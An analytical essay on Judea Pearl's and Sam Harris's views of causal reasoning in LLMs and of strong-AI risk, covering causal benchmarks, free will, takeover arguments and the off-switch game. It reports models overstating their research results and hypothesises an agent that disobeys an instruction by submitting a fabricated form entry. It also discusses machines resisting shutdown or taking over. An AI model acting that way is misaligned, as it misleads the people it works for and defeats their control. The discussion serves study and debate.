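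*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most demanding of these tests. Agents had a budget for observations and experiments on variables with random names, and had to find the direct causes of an outcome Y. Suppose X affects Y only through M. Raising X changes Y, so X looks like a direct cause. To rule that out, you have to change X while holding M fixed and see that Y doesn't change.

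Many models never ran a controlled experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none in 15 attempts, even when given the causal diagram. Yet when Liu and colleagues gave it data from controlled experiments, it identified the causes correctly in 14 of 15 cases. Across 13 models, 94.5% of the errors arose from how the models gathered evidence and few from how they interpreted it. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes every time. Two other models that experimented unprompted did so only 60% and 53% of the time.

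Astra could not have memorized the answers, since the names were random and the causal models artificial. It had surely read about the method, but so have human scientists. The invented worlds were simple, with linear effects and no hidden confounders, and a standard statistical procedure solved 299 of 300 trials with the same budget, so a competent statistician could have done what Astra did. But Astra chose the right method in an unfamiliar setting and carried it out without the coaching that ChatGPT had needed three years earlier.

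### Summaries and scientists

Pearl was still skeptical in January 2026, when he returned to Making Sense. He told Harris that LLMs summarize models of the world that people have written down and do not discover them from data. An LLM learns about a treatment from what doctors wrote, not from hospital records, and the doctors already had a model of the disease. Harris asked whether LLMs could be given the raw data as well. Pearl answered that the ladder of causation also limits what can be learned from raw data. He thought LLMs were a step forward, but that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, not just more data and computing power.

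He is right about hospital records on their own. But an LLM agent that can run an experiment and read the result isn't limited to passive records or other people's accounts. In Liu and colleagues' test, the agent's evidence about the variables came from its own observations and interventions. The gap between experiments and counterfactuals remains, for doctors as well as for agents. Doctors bridge it with assumptions, many of which they took from books.

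Pearl's claim about scaling is harder to test because developers have changed much more than the size of their models. They now also train them to reason at length and to act, and reasoning alone raised GPT-5.5's score on CLadder by 13 points. If Pearl meant that a bigger GPT-4 trained on more text would never have become an AGI, he may well be right, but probably no one will spend the money to test that.

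"Summary" is also a poor description of what AI has done in mathematics. AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Nobody had written those proofs down for an LLM to summarize. However, they have little bearing on Pearl's main argument, because a proof follows from axioms and doesn't require ruling out hidden confounders.

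Such questions would come up for the robot scientist that Pearl asked for in his 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, because it would have to deal with the world. Researchers are building such systems. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses an LLM to write out possible mechanisms and statistical methods to choose experiments that would distinguish between them. This is close to the hybrid of LLMs and causal models that Pearl told Molak he already knew how to handle.

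AI systems have had much less impressive results in open-ended research than in mathematics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

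Neither study isolates causal reasoning, and the agents could instead have failed because they lacked good ideas or good judgment. But the failures are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that most models were worse at designing experiments than at interpreting them. GPT-6 Astra earned its perfect score on problems where someone else had already chosen the variables and the question.

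## Whether strong AI is dangerous: Harris's worry and Pearl's change of mind

The strong AI that Pearl and Harris had in mind does not exist yet, so no benchmark can show whether it would be dangerous. The evidence is what the two men have said over about ten years and how good their reasons were. Pearl's view changed a good deal in that time, but it is hard to say exactly when.

### Why Pearl felt safe

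Pearl comes closest to arguing for his optimism in *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, the last chapter of *The Book of Why* (2018). It considers whether strong AI is a Pandora's box we should leave shut. Pearl answered that we should build it, because he believed we could make machines that tell good from evil at least as reliably as people do. Once we had, he thought, "many apocalyptic visions" would stop mattering. Jonathan Knee, a business professor who reviewed the book, called him "remarkably optimistic".

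The optimism rested on counterfactuals. For Pearl, a strong AI is a machine that can understand the sentence "I should have acted differently." Suppose it did x and the outcome was y. It needs to work out how likely a better outcome, y′, would have been if it had done x′ instead:

P(Y=y′ had X been x′ | X=x, Y=y)

The machine needs more than a causal model of the world for this, because it also has to reason about itself. Pearl would add a rough causal model of its own software and a memory of what it intended and what then happened. Such a machine could also question itself before acting, and Pearl wanted to tempt one and have it resist. A former smoker who feels like lighting up, for example, can treat the urge as evidence about himself and ask what would follow if he did the opposite.

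Pearl thought morality would follow from the same software. Once a machine can reflect on its own actions, he believed, empathy and fairness need only "another agent added to the equation". He rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because fixed rules end up contradicting each other. He preferred to give machines empathy, foresight and self-restraint and let them make their own decisions.

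The weak point is the word "better". Regret has roughly this form:

regret = value of what would have happened − value of what did happen

The causal model supplies the two outcomes, but the values used to judge them have to come from somewhere else. In the chapter's example, a household robot vacuums while its owner is asleep and wakes him. If the robot gives weight to his sleep, it will regret vacuuming. If it values only clean floors, it has nothing to regret until he unplugs it, and then it may regret only that he heard the noise. Counterfactual reasoning doesn't require good values, since a swindler who thinks "I should have told a better lie" is using it too.

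Empathy has a similar problem. In the *Judea Pearl* episode of Lex Fridman's podcast, Pearl explained compassion as applying your model of yourself to someone else, so that you imagine them suffering as you do. But people can understand pain and still inflict it, as torturers do. And a machine that feels no pain would learn little about yours from its model of itself.

Pearl told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that a robot would be capable of evil when it consistently ignored the parts of its software that maintain social norms, such as compassion. He seems to have considered this risk comparable to the ordinary risk of raising children. "I used to feel safe about AI," he told Mackenzie in 2023, explaining that we take the same chance with teenagers, who think faster than we do. Occasionally one becomes a Putin, he said, but education usually works.

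Others held similar views. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) introduced alignment as a "much more futuristic and speculative danger" than hacking, bias or autonomous weapons.

However, Pearl also expressed worries about AI in 2019. Fridman released his interview with Pearl that December, but he mentions in it that it is Father's Day, so he must have recorded it by June. When Fridman asked whether he had concerns about the future of AI, Pearl said yes. He said we were building "a new species" that could exceed us, breed and take over the world, and we did not even understand what controlling it would mean. He added that he knew too little to contribute to the argument.

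Harris released his episode in August but may have recorded it before or after Fridman's. The Making Sense notes contain nothing about danger, and Harris no longer remembers whether alignment came up. Most people sound calm about AI next to Harris, so Pearl may have too, even if he already held the worry he expressed to Fridman. Perhaps nobody had asked him directly before, either.

### Free will

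Pearl and Harris certainly discussed free will in 2019. Pearl had been a guest on the podcast only once by 2023, so the part of the discussion that reappeared that year in The Essential Sam Harris compilation *Making Sense of Free Will* came from this conversation. The compilation's notes describe Pearl as using causation "to tease out a freedom of will", while Harris maintains in the same program that free will does not exist.

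They disagree less than this suggests. Like Harris, Pearl calls free will an illusion and thinks that physical causes determine what we do. But he considers himself a compatibilist, meaning that he sees no conflict between this and our sense of having options, and he wants to know what purpose that sense serves. In his soccer example, a coach who tells a player "You should have passed the ball to Charlie" cannot say which of the player's neural pathways need adjusting, and could never list all the situations in which the advice applies, but the player's brain can work out both. Pearl conjectured that robots would play better soccer if they corrected each other in this way, as though each could have done otherwise.

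Harris and Pearl can both be right because they use "could have" differently. For Harris, nobody could have done otherwise if the whole universe had been in exactly the same state. Pearl's "could have" is about a model in which you change one decision and keep the rest the same. The firing squad puzzle is deterministic, yet it makes sense to ask what would have happened if the first rifleman had not fired. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, an essay by one of Harris's critics, agrees with him that the benefits of believing in free will are no evidence that it exists. That is true, but Pearl was giving a reason to build the sensation of free will into robots, not a proof that the sensation is accurate. The essay also quotes Harris as saying, "There is no free will, but choices matter", which Pearl could accept.

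The dispute over free will has little bearing on risk. A machine wouldn't need free will to be dangerous, just as a chess program doesn't need it to beat you. But Pearl counts the ability to notice what you are about to do and do something else as part of free will, and that ability might matter. He traced it to children, who know what they are supposed to do, playfully do the opposite, and watch what happens. *The Book of Why* describes this ability as the beginning of moral responsibility. But a machine that can overrule a bad impulse can presumably overrule a good instruction too, and Pearl's later argument that strong AI is dangerous starts from the same kind of play.

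### Harris's case for worry

Harris made his case in a 2016 TED talk. Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, promised his audience a scenario "both terrifying and likely to occur", and said that most of them would find it cool instead of frightening. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, sets out the three assumptions behind it:

- Intelligence is a product of information processing in physical systems.
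- We will continue to improve our intelligent machines.
- Human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible.

The best evidence for the first assumption is the brain. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, Harris (2015) described it as "1,200 cc of salty porridge" that had somehow acquired general intelligence, and he saw no reason why a computer couldn't. The second assumption requires only that progress continues, at whatever speed, so Harris was not reassured that some researchers thought superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away.

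If the assumptions are true, machines will eventually be more intelligent than people, unless some disaster stops the work. The assumptions don't cover what those machines would do. Harris addressed that by comparing people to ants. We don't hate ants, but we destroy them without a second thought when they get in the way of something we want, such as a new building. Machines could treat us with similar disregard, "whether they are conscious or not".

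So the danger depends on a further premise, that the machines' goals would conflict with ours and we would fail to correct them in time. Harris defended this premise mainly by pointing to speed. He said electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine only as clever as a team of MIT researchers would do 20,000 years of their work every week. The arithmetic is right (a million weeks is about 19,000 years), but a machine with faster circuits does not necessarily think faster, since one thought may take a vast number of operations. Faster circuits also would not speed up experiments on cells or people. Even a much smaller speed advantage would make a machine hard to supervise, though, and Harris feared that rival companies and governments would race to get it.

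Pearl did not dispute the three assumptions, and his own book calls strong AI with causal understanding "a realizable promise". His optimism in 2018 conflicted with Harris's ant analogy, because he expected to be able to teach machines to behave better than people do toward ants.

### What changed Pearl's mind

By 2023 Pearl no longer trusted the comparison with teenagers. These teenagers, he told Mackenzie, would be "a hundred million times faster than you" and have access to a hundred million times more knowledge. At that speed, a machine would get about three years of thinking for every second of a person's. Pearl can't have meant the number literally, since he also spoke of machines a million times more powerful than people and ten million times smarter. But education depends on catching mistakes while they are still small, and that becomes difficult long before the ratio reaches a hundred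 million.

The comparison has another flaw. Teenagers already have a capacity for shame and affection, they depend on other people, and they can't copy themselves. Education relies on all of this, and even a slow machine might have none of it.

Mackenzie reminded Pearl of their book's idea that regret could help machines make ethical judgments. Pearl still expected AGI to have regret and responsibility, implemented with counterfactual logic. But he said that however well we programmed the "guards of responsibility", the new species might decide to dominate the world, as *Homo sapiens* had done when it wiped out the Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*. (Scientists still dispute why both disappeared.) With this warning, Pearl gave up the most hopeful part of the 2018 argument, because a machine could understand that it should have acted differently and still not do what we would want.

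Pearl had no remedy. He said you could form a committee to regulate AI, but he did not know what the committee would do.

Pearl went further with Harris on Making Sense in January 2026. Harris asked about the British mathematician I. J. Good's fear of an "intelligence explosion", which Good had suggested in 1965 would follow once a machine was better than people at designing machines. Pearl replied that he saw no computational impediment to it. He said an AGI could take over, and he could imagine it acquiring free will, consciousness and a desire to play around with people. He intended to continue his research anyway because he wanted to understand human intelligence.

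Harris complained that people running the main AI companies put the chance of destroying humanity at something like 20% but carried on as fast as they could. He said the Manhattan Project physicists had also worried that their bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but they had calculated that the risk was infinitesimal. Pearl dismissed the percentages. He said nobody has a theory that predicts whether we can control strong AI, so anyone who says 20% or 5% has no basis for the number.

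Pearl is right that no theory produces these numbers. But he had told Fridman that a probability is "a degree of uncertainty that an agent has about the world", and by that definition an executive who says 20% is at least reporting how worried he is. Harris's complaint doesn't depend on the number being accurate, because it is odd to believe that your work has a one in five chance of killing everybody and speed up anyway. Pearl himself said only that nothing in the theory of computation rules out a takeover, which means that one is possible but may still be very unlikely.

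### The exploration argument

Harris then asked why some people are confident that a machine could never form goals its makers had not anticipated. Pearl answered that any intelligent system has to explore its environment by playing, like a baby in a crib finding out why one toy makes a noise and another doesn't. In his view, this is how it learns to understand and control its surroundings. People are part of those surroundings, so Pearl asked what would prevent the system from playing with us.

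The causal hierarchy theorem supports the first step by showing that a machine that only watched would have to get its causal knowledge from somewhere else. In 2023 Pearl had already connected this with domination, saying that a machine scientist would improve its theories by making small changes and trying them out. It might try taking over the world and "decide it's fun".

But people can be studied without experimenting on them. Doctors know a lot about poisons without poisoning anyone, because they can study accidents and read about earlier cases. Pearl spent decades developing methods for working out the effects of actions that nobody can ethically try. A machine that used these methods could avoid its most dangerous experiments.

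Exploring people also doesn't have to harm them. Babies experiment on their parents, and medical researchers experiment on volunteers under strict rules. Pearl asks a good question about what would prevent the machine from playing with us, but failing to think of an answer doesn't prove there isn't one.

Power and speed make the question more serious. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each experiment has a one in a million chance of doing irreversible damage, independently of the others. After a million experiments, the chance that at least one has done so is

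1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A baby is safe to have around partly because it can't do much damage. A machine with a good causal model could foresee and avoid many disasters, which would make each experiment less risky, but only if it cared about avoiding them. The argument from regret has the same gap.

Play also doesn't explain why a machine would stick to a harmful plan once it had found one. A more common argument in AI safety, which Harris alluded to when he mentioned "instrumental goals", does explain this. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more if nobody turns it off and it controls more resources, even if it has no sense of fun. Pearl's argument is more useful for explaining how a machine might find a strategy that its makers never thought to forbid.

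### Russell's proposal and LeCun's reply

Stuart Russell, another of Harris's guests in 2019, has proposed a way to remove the motive. His machine's only aim is to do what people want, and it remains uncertain about what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, shows why this might make a machine accept being turned off. Suppose it is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to you and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It can act, turn itself off, or let you decide:

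Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Turn itself off: 0

Let you decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does best by letting you decide, because you will stop it exactly when the action would be bad. This advantage depends on the machine's uncertainty. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by asking, and if it also thinks you might stop it by mistake, it does better not to ask.

Pearl told Harris that this was a nice frame, but that he saw nothing to stop the new species from bypassing the guidelines and playing. His objection treats Russell's idea as a set of restrictions on a machine that has other goals. In the mathematics, the machine's only goal is to do what people want, so it has no reason to bypass anything. The objection is stronger when applied to the engineering, because nobody knows how to make sure that a machine trained to explore ends up with that goal rather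 than one that only looked like it during training. A machine that is uncertain about what people want would also have a reason to experiment on them to find out.

Harris tentatively named Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, as someone who might disagree about unanticipated goals. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". They argued that humans evolved that drive as a social species whose members competed for status, and that AI has no such history.

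In a public Facebook discussion that October, Russell objected that a machine needs no such drive. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. LeCun replied that you would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that its makers could add new ones when it misbehaved. He compared these safeguards to the education and laws that shape people. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a machine with hard-wired basic drives that learning could not change.

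LeCun's point about evolution is a good answer to Pearl's Neanderthal example, but it doesn't address the exploration argument, in which the machine starts out merely curious. LeCun's confidence in safeguards resembles the confidence in education that Pearl had lost by 2023. Adding a safeguard after each failure works if people notice the failures and can survive them. Pearl had come to doubt both conditions for a machine that thinks so much faster than its makers.

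### Doubting LLMs and fearing AGI

Pearl's fear of AGI is compatible with his view that LLMs will not lead to it, because he fears what would happen if any method succeeded. LeCun also thinks that LLMs are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, but he is not afraid of reaching it. Pearl's doubts about LLMs affect his worry mainly because, if he is right, there is more time before AGI arrives. In 2023 he told Mackenzie that he was torn: he regretted that ChatGPT was drawing resources away from general AI, but it might be "a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid", since the distraction could keep us safe.

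He thought existing systems could do harm. He distinguished AGI from the misuse of systems like ChatGPT by dictators who want to control a population or businesses that distort data for profit, and he wanted some regulation to prevent that misuse.

An LLM agent could also do harm in a way that fits neither category. Suppose a company gives an agent the routine job of testing an online form and tells it not to submit anything. The test won't finish without a submission, so the agent submits a made-up entry, and the person who receives it wastes an afternoon on it.

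Nobody in this imaginary case has told the agent to do harm, and it is far from the superhuman species that Pearl feared. It acts more like an employee who is persistent but misguided than like a baby at play. The company could add a safeguard, as LeCun would expect, but that works only if somebody notices the false entry, just as a parent has to know about a teenager's mistake to correct it.
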